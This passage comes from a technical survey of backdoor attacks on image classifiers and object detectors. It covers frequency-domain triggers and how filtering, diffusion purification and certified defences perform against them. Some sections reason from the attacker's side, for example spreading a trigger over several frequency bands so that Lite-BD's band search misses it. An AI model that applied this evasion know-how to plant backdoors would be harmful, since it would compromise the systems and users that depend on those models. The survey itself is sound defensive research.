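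*Checkerboard* tested filters and JPEG on a newer clean-label attack. Its default trigger alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by 10 grey levels. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images was enough to reach an ASR of 95.72% with a clean accuracy of 94.55%. About two thirds of the trigger's energy is in one DCT coefficient, (31, 31), which FTrojan also uses, so a low-pass filter should work well.

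The table compares the measured results with the share of the trigger's amplitude that each filter should leave, calculated from the filter's weights. All the Gaussian filters are 3 × 3, and σ is their standard deviation in pixels.

| Filter | Trigger amplitude left (%) | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95.72 | 94.55 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 33 | 95.97 | 94.29 |
| Mean, 3 × 3 | 11 | 65.07 | 93.00 |
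| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 8 | 0.85 | 92.47 |
| Mean, 5 × 5 | 4 | 1.18 | 88.41 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 93.08 |

A mean filter replaces each pixel with the unweighted average of its window. In a 3 × 3 window, five pixels of the pattern have one sign and four have the other, so a ninth of the amplitude remains. The Gaussian with σ = 2 weights the pixels almost equally too, so it leaves more of this trigger than the narrower one with σ = 1, which means that a wider blur can be a worse defence.

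The Gaussian with σ = 1 lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points, whereas a Gaussian filter of the same size lowered it by 17.40 points in the FTrojan experiment. A likely reason is that the networks in *Checkerboard* also trained on filtered images. The ASRs also suggest that this training matters. With the test trigger at twice its normal strength, the Gaussian with σ = 2 leaves about 1.5 grey levels of the pattern, yet the ASR was only 1.04%. The 3 × 3 mean filter leaves 1.1 levels of the normal trigger, and the ASR was 65.07%. The network trained with the Gaussian may never have learned the trigger because the filter had already weakened it too much in the training images.

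Setting high-frequency DCT coefficients to zero reduced clean accuracy even less. Removing the 4 × 4 highest frequencies, or 16 of 1,024 coefficients, cut the ASR to 1.18% and left clean accuracy at 94.72%. Removing the 16 × 16 highest, a quarter of all coefficients, still left clean accuracy at 93.99%. One more row and column would also cover FTrojan's coefficient at (15, 15), so a filter of this kind could probably remove both of FTrojan's waves while lowering accuracy by about a point. The trade-off therefore looks far from fundamental for FTrojan.

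JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 85 kept the ASR below 1%, even when the test trigger was twice as strong. This is better than the rounding formula predicts. The default trigger changes the highest-frequency brightness coefficient of an 8 × 8 block by about 66, and the standard rounding step for that coefficient is 99 at quality 50 and 50 at quality 75. Rounding should therefore turn the change into 99 or 50 rather than remove it. Either the encoder used different steps or something besides rounding weakened the attack.

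*Checkerboard* also tested a filter built for this exact trigger. It measures how much of the alternating pattern an image contains and subtracts that amount. Clean accuracy stayed at 94.72%, but the ASR fell only to 50.04%, and it was 89.19% when the test trigger was twice as strong. In theory, the subtraction should remove the pattern completely at any strength. It might fail because of clipping. The trigger cannot make black pixels darker or white pixels brighter, so it is weaker in those areas, and subtracting the same average amount everywhere leaves some of it behind. A stronger trigger causes more clipping, which fits the higher ASR, but probably too few CIFAR-10 images have large black or white areas for clipping to explain the whole result.

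### Moving the trigger to lower frequencies

A lower-frequency variant of the same trigger restored much of the attack. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy measured on the networks that have the default trigger's backdoor:

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Default trigger, ASR (%) | Variant, ASR (%) | Variant at double strength, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 89.73 | 0.85 | 3.10 | 52.67 |
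| JPEG, quality 75 | 91.49 | 0.80 | 23.87 | 94.64 |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 92.41 | 0.64 | 47.54 | 98.44 |
| 4 × 4 highest frequencies removed | 94.72 | 1.18 | 51.54 | 97.76 |
| 16 × 16 highest frequencies removed | 93.99 | 0.69 | 25.31 | 88.43 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 93.08 | 0.67 | 70.84 | 99.84 |
| Mean, 5 × 5 | 88.41 | 1.18 | 15.30 | 72.64 |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the variant used 100 poisoned images and the default only 20. The paper does not report how the default trigger performs against these defences with 100 images. More poisoned images could help the attack against filters that leave some of the default pattern, but would hardly help against one that leaves 1% of it.

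A moderate blur even helped the variant, whose attack success rate rose from 43.50% with a Gaussian blur of σ = 0.5 to 70.84% with σ = 1. If the networks were trained on filtered images, the blur may have removed fine detail that would otherwise have competed with the trigger.

Moving the trigger to lower frequencies has two drawbacks for the attacker. In a test with no filters, 20 poisoned images and both patterns at equal strength, the lower-frequency pattern reached an ASR of 33.93%, compared with 95.72% for the default, which is consistent with the masking argument. The attack also needed a strong trigger at test time for its best results. Changing every pixel by 20 grey levels gives a PSNR of about 22 decibels, a larger total change than the white corner square makes.

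On 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet photographs, the defences were again effective against the default trigger but much less so against the variant. JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 85 held the default's ASR to about 0.2%. With the variant and a test trigger 1.5 times as strong as in training, the ASR was 67.86% at quality 50 and 82.53% at quality 75. In both cases, clean accuracy stayed within two points of its original 69.94%, but compression did not stop the attack.

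## Rebuilding the input with generative models

A filter that removes a trigger also removes detail that the classifier may need. A generative model, a neural network that produces realistic images, can fill in plausible detail, so a defender can damage an image enough to break the trigger and then use the model to repair it. The model has to base the repair partly on the damaged image, or it would produce a picture of something else, and the part it uses may still contain the trigger.

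### Replacing a suspicious region

Februus, which Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe published in 2020, replaces only part of the image. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influences the prediction, cuts out that region and fills the hole with generated content. It needs access to the model's internals and relies on the trigger being in one place.

Wang and colleagues tested Februus against their attack, FTrojan. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 99.55% to 76.73%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.42% to 10.60%, about chance level for ten classes. The remaining ASR is a poor measure of how many triggers survived, because a model that gave three quarters of all repaired images the target label, with or without a trigger, would produce similar figures.

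*Mask and Restore* (2023) introduced BDMAE, which needs no access to the model's internals. It locates likely trigger regions and rebuilds them with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing parts of images. In *SemPurify* (2026), Yu, Meerza and colleagues tested BDMAE on ResNet-34 networks with a 5% poisoning rate. Without a defence, every attack success rate (ASR) in this table was at least 98.9%.

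| Trigger | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | Triggered images labelled correctly on CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR on GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.66 | 86.17 | 0.30 |
| Random noise, blended at 20% | 30.51 | 30.11 | 17.67 |
| Cartoon, blended at 10% | 97.00 | 2.80 | 98.20 |
| WaNet warp | 57.27 | 32.58 | 14.64 |

BDMAE removed the patch almost perfectly but hardly affected the cartoon. It also kept images closer to their originals than the other defences did in most tests. Yu and colleagues point out that this similarity is no advantage when BDMAE fails to find the trigger, because the trigger stays in the image.

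### TRIM and the size of a region

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents a more systematic method, TRIM, which uses a segmentation network to divide the image into regions such as objects and parts of objects. TRIM fills in one region at a time, sends each altered image to the classifier, and marks the region as suspicious if the label changes. It then fills in all the marked regions of the original image together. It uses simple interpolation on small images and the image generator Stable Diffusion on large ones.

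Removing the main object would also change the label, so TRIM ignores regions above an area threshold, 0.25 by default. This protects clean images but limits the size of the triggers TRIM can remove.

TRIM cut the ASR of an attack listed as "Blended" from 100% to 6.13% on CIFAR-10, with 87.87% clean accuracy. Blend usually covers the whole image, but the description of these results gives a trigger size of 3 × 3 pixels for every attack. The blended trigger was therefore apparently a small, partly transparent patch on less than 1% of the image, so the result provides no evidence about whole-image triggers.

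A faint wave has no outline for the segmentation network to find, so the regions would follow the objects in the photograph. Filling in a quarter of the picture would leave about three quarters of the wave. In the simple model used earlier for overlays, a trigger that shifts the network's response by 5σ would still shift it by 3.75σ, above the 3σ threshold. The label would usually stay the same, and TRIM would mark nothing.

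TRIM might still stop a whole-image trigger that is barely strong enough to work. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy argue that removing some parts of a scattered trigger can weaken the rest enough to make the attack fail, and TRIM cut the ASR of one distributed attack from 88.21% to 2.03%. However, that trigger consisted of separate local pieces rather than a pattern covering the whole image.

Allowing larger regions does not solve the problem. In a test with a 24 × 24 patch on larger photographs, raising the segmentation limit from 0.15 to 0.50 lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and raised the ASR from 3.6% to 12.1%.

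### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification does not require the defender to find the trigger. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, and it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To purify an existing image, the defender adds a moderate amount of noise and then uses the model to remove it.

For an image $x_0$, the noised version at step $t$ is

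$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the original image plus noise with standard deviation

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

An orthonormal transform leaves the strength of this noise unchanged, so noise with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels in every pixel has a standard deviation of 30 in every frequency coefficient. A low-frequency coefficient that varies by hundreds between photographs is still easy to estimate, but a high-frequency coefficient that varies by 10 is hidden by the noise, and the model has to generate a replacement.

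Let $\sigma_k$ be the natural standard deviation of coefficient $k$. If natural coefficients follow bell curves around zero, the best estimate of the original coefficient is the noisy one multiplied by

$$g_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2+s^2}$$

The denoiser cannot distinguish the image from the trigger in this calculation, so it applies the same factor to both. Suppose $\sigma_k=570/f$, with $f=\sqrt{k_1^2+k_2^2}$. On a 32 × 32 image, this corresponds to pixels that vary by about 50 grey levels. The table gives the share of a trigger's amplitude that should remain.

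| Noise, $s$ | (4, 4) | (8, 8) | (15, 15) | (31, 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 88% | 63% |
| 30 | 92% | 74% | 45% | 16% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% | 7% | 2% |

A smooth trigger should therefore remain almost intact under moderate noise. To halve it at (4, 4), the defender needs noise of about 100, which also removes half of the input's information about the picture at that frequency and nearly all the fine detail. A noise level of 30 should weaken FTrojan's waves at (15, 15) and (31, 31) much more than it weakens a smooth trigger.

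As with filters, how much of a broadband trigger survives depends on the shape of its spectrum. The earlier example shifts every coefficient by a tenth of its natural standard deviation, which gives a separation of 3.2. For noise of 30, the average of $g_k$ over all 1,024 coefficients is 0.43. If the diffusion model restores the lost natural variation, the separation for a network that learned the original trigger falls to about 1.4. A trigger with equal energy at every frequency would retain about 32% of its separation.

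Diffusion models use more than the spectrum, so these are rough predictions. A model may remove a pattern because it looks unnatural, or restore a strong pattern as part of the scene. The second may happen with SIG's sine wave. At an amplitude of 20 grey levels, it would shift a single coefficient by about 450, far more than the noise would, so the model could easily preserve it as stripes.

*Mask and Restore* compared BDMAE with DiffPure, an existing diffusion method designed against adversarial noise (tiny changes computed to fool an ordinary network). On 500 test images, DiffPure removed backdoor triggers only partly and also lowered clean accuracy. The damage was clearest on faces, where recognition depends on fine features that the diffusion model may redraw incorrectly.

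At ICML 2025, Pei and colleagues presented a diffusion method that removes adversarial noise while keeping the input's low frequencies. This helps preserve the picture when the unwanted change is mainly at high frequencies. The method would probably also preserve a smooth trigger, but this is an inference, since adversarial noise and backdoor triggers are different threats.

### ZIP: keeping the blurred image

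*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ZIP, which also keeps the coarse content of the input. ZIP blurs the image, then uses a diffusion model to fill in the missing detail. It is "zero-shot" because the defender needs no clean or triggered examples.

Let $A$ be an operation that replaces each block of pixels with its average, and $A^\dagger$ one that enlarges the result to the original size. Any image splits into two parts:

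$$x=A^\dagger A x+(I-A^\dagger A)x$$

ZIP splits an image into block averages and the detail within each block. For example, with blocks of two pixels, a row with values 1, 3, 5, 7 splits into averages of 2, 2, 6, 6 and detail of −1, 1, −1, 1. At each denoising step, ZIP takes the averages from the blurred input and the detail from the diffusion model.

For a triggered image $x+p$, ideal purification would subtract the blurred trigger $A^\dagger Ap$ from the first part. The defender doesn't know $p$, so ZIP leaves this term out. Shi and colleagues show that the purified image is then

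$$\hat x_0=x_0+A^\dagger Ap+\delta$$

where $x_0$ is the ideal result and $\delta$ is an error that disappears when blurred. In other words, the blurred trigger stays in the image. A trigger of +10, −10, +10, −10 vanishes when one averages pairs of pixels, while +10, +10, −10, −10 survives completely.

Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels keeps 82% of the amplitude of a wave at (4, 4) but less than 1% at (15, 15) or (31, 31). Shi and colleagues justify ignoring the blurred trigger partly by noting that most backdoor attacks leave strong high-frequency traces, but the smooth trigger does not. They also argue that a diffusion model is unlikely to reproduce an artificial trigger because its training photographs contain nothing similar. However, a faint smooth pattern may look enough like uneven lighting for the model to reproduce it.

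ZIP has two additions that could weaken what remains of the trigger. It gives the diffusion model more control towards the end of the process, so the final image can depart from the blurred input. It also runs a second version of the procedure that keeps a greyscale copy of the input and has the model generate the colours. It averages the results of the two versions at each step.

The greyscale copy should help against FTrojan, whose standard trigger changes only the two colour channels. Neither that copy nor the blurred one would contain much of the trigger's wave pattern, so ZIP should remove it. However, the comparisons below did not test ZIP on FTrojan.

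### SampDetox: light noise, then strong noise

*SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) notes that strong noise destroys the picture as well as the trigger, so its defence uses two strengths of noise. According to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), SampDetox first adds light noise to the whole image to suppress faint triggers, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Next, it uses structural similarity, a measure of how closely two images match region by region, to find visible triggers, and applies strong noise to those regions before denoising again.

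This combination is suited to faint high-frequency triggers and conspicuous patches. A faint, smooth trigger could get past both stages, because light noise does not cover its low frequencies and the trigger has no distinct region for the second stage to find.

Yu and colleagues tested two whole-image triggers that differ in spectrum. One blends in random noise at a weight of 20%, and the other blends in a cartoon at 10%. The cartoon should have a larger share of its energy at low frequencies. Imagenette is a set of ten classes from ImageNet, here at 256 × 256 pixels. SemPurify, their own defence, blurs the image and restores it with a text-to-image model. These are the ASRs after each defence:

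| Dataset | Blended picture | ZIP (%) | SampDetox (%) | SemPurify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.60 | 0.72 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cartoon | 1.23 | 1.19 | 2.37 |
| GTSRB | Random noise | 3.42 | 2.82 | 0.15 |
| GTSRB | Cartoon | 11.55 | 10.41 | 5.27 |
| Imagenette | Random noise | 4.58 | 97.71 | 0.28 |
| Imagenette | Cartoon | 15.77 | 1.19 | 6.11 |

The cartoon survived better than the noise in seven of the nine comparisons, even though the attacker blended it in at half the weight. This result agrees with the spectral argument. But most of the rates are low, so covering the whole image is clearly not enough to defeat these methods.

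SampDetox's failure on Imagenette goes against the prediction that noise should easily remove a noise-like trigger. Image size probably contributed. A 256 × 256 image has 64 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one, so the same faint random pattern gives a network at least eight times the separation, and a residue too weak to activate the backdoor in a small image can still activate it in a large one. Purification also appears to have been weak at this size, because clean accuracy fell only from 86.19% to 85.07%, and Yu and colleagues could still see noise in the purified images.

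### SemPurify and how much of the input to keep

SemPurify gives its generator the blurred picture, a list of tags such as "church" and "tower", and a numerical summary of finer visual features. A pretrained image-tagging network extracts the tags and features from the unblurred input. Yu and colleagues found that a patch did not make this network add tags for the attacker's target, which suggests that the tags carry little information from the trigger.

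The features carry more detail than the tags. For the cartoon trigger on Imagenette, this detail made the repaired images easier to classify correctly but also left more of the trigger. Guidance by tags alone reduced the ASR to 0.31%, but clean accuracy was only 56.78%. With the features alone, the ASR was 6.96% and clean accuracy was 73.42%. With both, they were 6.11% and 79.36%.

SemPurify still had the highest average rate of correct labels on triggered images in these tests. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 85.00%, compared with 74.45% for SampDetox and 71.71% for ZIP. The tests did not include either SIG or the smooth trigger, or any attack on chosen frequency coefficients.

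*BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to its use of the same global purification for every trigger, and proposes handling three kinds of trigger one after another. This could help when the kinds need different treatment, but the defence must first recognise them. Yu and colleagues note that BDFirewall needs clean images to set its detection thresholds.

### Lite-BD: testing one band at a time

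*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) combines a repair network with a search through the spectrum. Miah and Bi first compared ten ways of damaging an image and then reversing the damage, against five attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Shrinking and then enlarging the image reduced the ASR most, by an average of 83.6 percentage points, but also reduced clean accuracy by 38.4 points. Blurring and then sharpening reduced the ASR by 82.4 points and clean accuracy by 32.0. With so few images, the 1.2-point difference in ASR hardly justifies preferring one method to the other.

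Lite-BD reduces the accuracy loss by enlarging the shrunken image with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail. These networks are much faster than diffusion models. Miah and Bi tried two, Real-ESRGAN and SwinIR.

The defence then works as follows:

1. It shrinks the image by a random factor, enlarges it with the super-resolution network and asks the classifier for a label. If the label differs from that of the original image, it returns the rebuilt image.
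2. If the label is unchanged, it computes the Fourier transform of the rebuilt image and divides the spectrum into rings from low to high frequency.
3. It sets one ring to zero, converts the result back into an image and asks for a label. It repeats this for every ring, always starting from the full rebuilt image.
4. If removing a ring changes the label, it keeps that version. If several rings do, it chooses the highest-frequency one, whose removal should harm the picture least, and then sharpens the edges.
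5. If no ring changes the label, it returns the original image.

Lite-BD treats a changed label as evidence of a trigger, but damaging a clean image can also change its label. Each extra test adds another chance of flagging a clean image by mistake.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Miah and Bi tested ten attacks on a ResNet-18. The table shows results for six of them and the average over all ten, using the Real-ESRGAN version of Lite-BD. "Correct" means the share of triggered images that receive their original label after the defence.

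| Trigger | ZIP, ASR (%) | SampDetox, ASR (%) | Lite-BD, ASR (%) | ZIP, correct (%) | SampDetox, correct (%) | Lite-BD, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 6 × 6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 91.1 |
| Blend | 6.4 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 83.8 |
| WaNet | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 87.7 |
| BppAttack | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 83.2 | 76.9 | 90.3 |
| SIG | 92.0 | 30.7 | 35.6 | 7.9 | 30.9 | 42.8 |
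| Smooth trigger | 74.8 | 40.0 | 1.6 | 25.4 | 51.1 | 89.3 |
| Average of ten | 40.4 | 29.4 | 7.2 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 82.1 |

Without a defence, every attack had a success rate of at least 99.7%. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 87.9% with ZIP, 77.9% with SampDetox and 88.2% with Lite-BD.

ZIP's results for SIG and the smooth trigger fit the prediction that a low-frequency trigger survives blurring and regeneration. WaNet and BppAttack also affect the whole image, but ZIP reduced their ASR to about 5%. WaNet depends on small displacements at edges, which a generator redraws. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, and averaging creates new ones.

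The BadNets result shows that even a patch can survive ZIP. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models reconstruct the patch because it is fairly large. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests on CIFAR-10 also support a link with size, with an ASR after ZIP of 5.56% for a 3 × 3 patch and 39.12% for a 7 × 7 one. The ASR was 0.90% with the 2 × 2 patch that Yu and colleagues used. Blurring removes less of a larger patch, so the scale of the trigger's features probably matters more here than how much of the image the trigger covers.

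Lite-BD's success against the smooth trigger came from the search through the spectrum. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Miah and Bi measured each stage alone:

| Trigger | Rebuilding only, ASR (%) | Band search only, ASR (%) | Both, ASR (%) | Both, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.0 | 98.2 | 1.7 | 92.1 |
| Blend | 3.8 | 84.2 | 1.4 | 84.5 |
| WaNet | 6.6 | 98.2 | 4.3 | 89.3 |
| SIG | 95.3 | 3.2 | 22.6 | 48.4 |
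| Smooth trigger | 94.4 | 21.1 | 11.1 | 74.8 |

Shrinking and rebuilding images had little effect on SIG or the smooth trigger. Because shrinking an image removes high frequencies first, this suggests that SIG is low-frequency, although Miah and Bi describe it as high-frequency.

Using both stages against SIG worked less well than using the band search alone. The super-resolution network may have sharpened SIG's smooth stripes. Sharper stripes contain additional waves at multiples of the original frequency, so removing one ring would no longer remove the whole pattern.

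The 1.6% ASR for the smooth trigger in the main comparison may be too low. The smaller test gave 11.1%, and with 1,000 images, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The Real-ESRGAN and SwinIR versions also have exactly the same ASR and share of correct labels for this trigger in the main comparison, although they rebuild images differently. Even 11.1% would be far below ZIP's 74.8%.

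Against the SIG attack on a MobileNetV1 network, Lite-BD reduced the attack success rate to 0.4%, but only 26.2% of the triggered images got their original label back. Most of the others must have been assigned to a class that was neither the original nor the attacker's target.

### Traffic signs and the cost in accuracy

On GTSRB, with a VGG-11 network, Lite-BD again did best against the two low-frequency triggers. The smooth trigger's ASR was 87.6% after ZIP, 51.0% after SampDetox and 0.0% after Lite-BD. SIG's ASR was only 68.0% without a defense, and it was 69.7% after ZIP, 62.2% after SampDetox and 2.6% after Lite-BD.

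Unlike its CIFAR-10 version, Blend kept an ASR of 77.4% under ZIP, 23.7% under SampDetox and 17.7% under Lite-BD. A result of about 6% on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict the result on another, because the images' natural spectrum and the backdoor's strength may both differ.

Lite-BD lowered average clean accuracy on GTSRB from 93.3% to 82.6%, compared with 92.9% for ZIP and 87.5% for SampDetox. Lite-BD's clean accuracy was 95.8% on the model with Blend's backdoor but only 61.3% on the one with WaNet's. SampDetox also restored the original label to more triggered images than Lite-BD did, with an average of 78.3% against 68.0%.

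Some of these GTSRB figures cannot come from the same set of images. For the LIRA attack, Lite-BD has a correct rate of 80.4% and an ASR of 51.5%, which total 131.9%. An image can count towards both only if its original class is the target class, and no GTSRB class is nearly common enough to account for the extra 31.9%. The large differences between defences are therefore more informative than the exact rates.

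ZIP and SampDetox also had an advantage in this comparison because, as Miah and Bi note, their diffusion models had trained on the datasets used in the tests, whereas Lite-BD's networks had trained on unrelated images. When Yu and colleagues tested all the defences without access to such data, average clean accuracy on GTSRB was 81.30% for ZIP and 51.94% for SampDetox. The two studies also used different classifiers, but a diffusion model trained on traffic signs should be better at redrawing them.

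Lite-BD took about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.70 for ZIP and 6.17 for SampDetox. But it must query the classifier repeatedly, which may cost money if another company hosts the classifier.

### Triggers that repeat in several bands

Lite-BD's search tests one ring at a time, so it works if removing a single ring disables the trigger. An attacker can defeat the search by making the trigger's parts redundant.

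Suppose the trigger has $B$ equal parts in different rings, which together shift the network's response by $d$ standard deviations. If the network gives the target label above a threshold of $\theta$, the trigger survives the loss of one ring when

$$\frac{B-1}{B}\,d>\theta$$

With $d=5$ and $\theta=3$, two parts are not enough, because removing one leaves 2.5, which is below $\theta$. With three parts, removing one leaves 3.3, so the label usually stays the same whichever ring Lite-BD removes. Lite-BD then returns the original image with the entire trigger in place.

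Testing combinations of rings would help, but each combination requires another query, and ten rings give 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. Removing more rings also changes the model's labels for more clean images.

FTrojan also uses two frequencies, but Lite-BD might still stop it. Halving the image's size by averaging neighbouring pixels removes almost all of the wave at (31, 31) and leaves about 55% of the wave at (15, 15). If the label stays the same after that, the band search has only one substantial wave left to remove. An attacker could avoid this by placing several waves at low frequencies, which the first stage leaves intact. Because of masking, such a trigger would probably need to be stronger.

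FIBA could be harder to stop than FTrojan because it changes many low-frequency amplitudes at once. Those frequencies also contain most of the picture, so removing a ring of frequencies to disable the trigger may also remove the object. Miah and Bi did not test either attack, so their experiments don't directly support these predictions.

### Purification for object detectors

Object detectors draw boxes around objects and label each one, so they need sharper images than a classifier that gives a single label. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the smooth trigger) presents a purification method for detectors. It builds on the observation behind TeCo that triggers are much more sensitive to some kinds of damage than to others.

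ODPure applies 15 kinds of damage to each image at three strengths, making 45 versions. A diffusion-based network repairs every version, and the detector processes them all. Real objects should appear in most versions and a trigger's false boxes in only a few, so ODPure groups overlapping boxes with the same label and discards those with too few neighbours (the standard minimum is 10). It then keeps the box with the highest confidence from each remaining group.

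One attack on a YOLO detector made it label other objects as people. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, ODPure reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 1.5%. With ODPure, the detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of finding and labelling objects, was 52.0%, close to a clean detector's 52.8%. ZIP reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8%, but mean average precision fell to 30.6%.

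All the triggers were patches, but three of them differed in texture. In an attack that makes the detector see an object where none exists, each patch measured 15 × 15 pixels and was half transparent. These are the results for YOLO on COCO:

| Patch | Success rate before (%) | Success rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Poké Ball picture | 99.8 | 29.2 |
| Solid white | 88.2 | 57.0 |

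The plain white patch survived best. Zeng, Duan and colleagues explain that its low frequencies resist the damage, and the repair network may then preserve what is left of it as part of the scene. Voting cannot remove a false object that appears in enough of the 45 versions. A smooth trigger spread across the whole image might survive for the same reason, but ODPure's experiments did not include one.

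Without the repair network, an attack that hides objects still succeeded 94.5% of the time on COCO, compared with 25.4% with the full method. Repairing all 45 versions takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, which is too slow for a moving car but may be acceptable for checking stored images.

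## What can be guaranteed when the trigger is unknown

An experiment can show that a defence stops certain triggers, but the next attacker may use a different one. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no trigger within stated limits can change a prediction. Some certificates set limits only on the trigger's total size, or only on the number of poisoned images, so they cover triggers of any shape and frequency. Abbasi and colleagues list certifiable defences among the persistent gaps in research on vision backdoors.

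### Certifying the training process

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with a majority vote over many randomly disturbed versions of the problem. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that the idea can certify against backdoors in theory, but found that existing methods, which add noise, had limited effectiveness. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, built a full training procedure around it:

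1. The defender makes $N$ copies of the training set and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every image in every copy.
2. The defender trains one network on each copy.
3. A hash of each network's weights determines one fixed noise image, which the defender adds to every input that network receives. The networks have only seen noisy images, and do poorly on clean ones.
4. The networks vote on the label. From the votes, the defender computes a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of the winning label and an upper bound $p_B$ on that of the runner-up.

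Let $\delta_i$ be the change that the trigger makes to training image $i$. The theorem states that if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}<\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

then the smoothed classifier would have given this input the same label if no training image had carried a trigger. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. With $p_A=0.977$ and $p_B=0.023$, for example, the limit on the right, called the radius, is $2\sigma$.

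The proof works because noise blurs the difference between the poisoned and clean training sets. If that difference is small compared with $\sigma$, the noisy copies of the two sets overlap so much that no training procedure can produce very different votes from them.

The left side is a Euclidean norm, the square root of a sum of squares. By Parseval's theorem, this norm and the strength of the added noise are the same whether measured in pixels or in frequency coefficients. The certificate therefore applies equally to a patch, a single wave and a broadband pattern of the same energy.

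### How large a trigger the certificate covers

FTrojan's PSNR of 40.9 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error of $10^{-4.09}$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and taking the square root gives a norm of 0.50. The theorem adds up squared changes over the whole training set, so 2,500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 5%, have a combined norm of $\sqrt{2500}\times 0.50=25$. The same calculation for other triggers gives:

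| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | Norm for one image | Combined norm for 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 40.9 | 0.50 | 25 |
| WaNet | 31.5 | 1.5 | 74 |
| White 4 × 4 corner square | 23.8 | 3.6 | 179 |

On CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues used 1,000 networks, $\sigma=0.2$ and an error rate of 0.1% for the bounds. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, the defender can only conclude that $p_A$ is at least about 0.993, which limits the radius to about 0.49. This radius is slightly smaller than FTrojan's change to a single image and about a fiftieth of the combined change. An attacker with 2,500 poisoned images could stay within it only by changing no more than six of the 3,072 colour values in each image, if each changes by one grey level.

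Neither more noise nor more networks is a practical way to certify a radius of 25. With 1,000 networks, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 10, ten times the full range from black to white. If $\sigma$ stayed at 0.2, the number of networks required would have about 3,400 digits, even if they always agreed. Weber and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that some classifier with the same vote probabilities fails just beyond it. A certificate for larger triggers must therefore use information about the classifier or the attack beyond the vote probabilities.

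Their experiments used much weaker attacks. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, with triggers of norm 0.1, or about 55 decibels. Of the test images on which the attack fooled an ordinary network, RAB correctly labeled and certified 24.5% with a one-pixel trigger, 24.1% with a four-pixel trigger and 24.1% with noise blended over the whole image. These rates are nearly equal, which is consistent with a certificate that depends only on the trigger's size. Clean accuracy fell from about 60% to 57%.

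These certified rates may be slightly too high. The printed definition compares the limit on the combined change with the norm of one trigger, which is correct only if the attacker poisons a single image. The printed algorithm, however, does divide by the square root of the number of poisoned images. In a separate CIFAR-10 test of differentially private training, which limits the influence of individual examples, the largest radius listed was 0.5.

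The guarantee also has two gaps, whatever the radius. First, it compares training sets with the same labels, so if the attacker relabelled 2,500 images, the trigger-free set still contains 2,500 wrong labels. This matters less for clean-label attacks, where removing the triggers leaves a clean set. Second, the incoming image carries the trigger whether or not the training set does. If a trigger fools even a clean network, as the optimised smooth trigger sometimes does, the certificate can hold while the predicted label is wrong.

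### Counting poisoned images instead

The guarantee from deep partition aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, holds for triggers of any size. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each and takes a vote. If the split does not depend on the images' content, altering one image affects only one network. This changes at most one vote and reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so altering $r$ images cannot change the result if the winner leads by more than $2r$ votes.

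This guarantee covers every possible trigger, including a bright patch or a full-strength broadband pattern. But for 2,500 poisoned images, the winning class needs a lead of more than 5,000 votes, and splitting CIFAR-10 into that many parts leaves fewer than ten images for each network. The checkerboard attack needed only 20 poisoned images, so a lead of 41 votes would be enough. Each of 250 networks could train on 200 images, but would be much less accurate.

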